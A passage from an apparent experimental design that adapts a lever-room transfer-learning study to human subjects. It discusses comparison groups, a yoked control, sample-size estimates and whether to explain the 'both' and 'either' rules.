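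The most important comparison is between the two groups that practised on different structures and were then given shuffled colours. Both had the same amount of practice and the same misleading cue, so a difference in their first tests should come from the kind of room they practised on. That difference could still reflect a habit of pushing more levers without understanding why, but a habit that affected only the first test wouldn't save nearly a whole test by the end.

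Subjects won't always choose the best test. Many who expect a "both" room will probably try two levers at a time, although the ideal solver tries four. The group that is told the rule shows how subjects behave when they certainly know it, and researchers can look for the same behaviour in the group that practised on "both" rooms. The group that reads a record is like a yoked control. If it does as well as the subjects who produced the records, the transfer didn't depend on performing the actions.

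If the number of tests varied by about two from subject to subject, detecting a saving of 0.9 would take about 80 subjects per group, or 560 in all. Recruiting that many people would be much harder than running that many models, so a human study might keep only the two main groups and the no-practice group. A second version ending in an "either" room would show whether the result depends on the choice of final room.

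Telling subjects about the two kinds of room makes exact predictions possible. The test can then show whether subjects carry over an expectation, but not whether they could have come up with the idea of "both" or "either" themselves. Leaving out the explanation would test that too, but subjects might then consider rules outside the 30, which would invalidate most of the numbers in the table.
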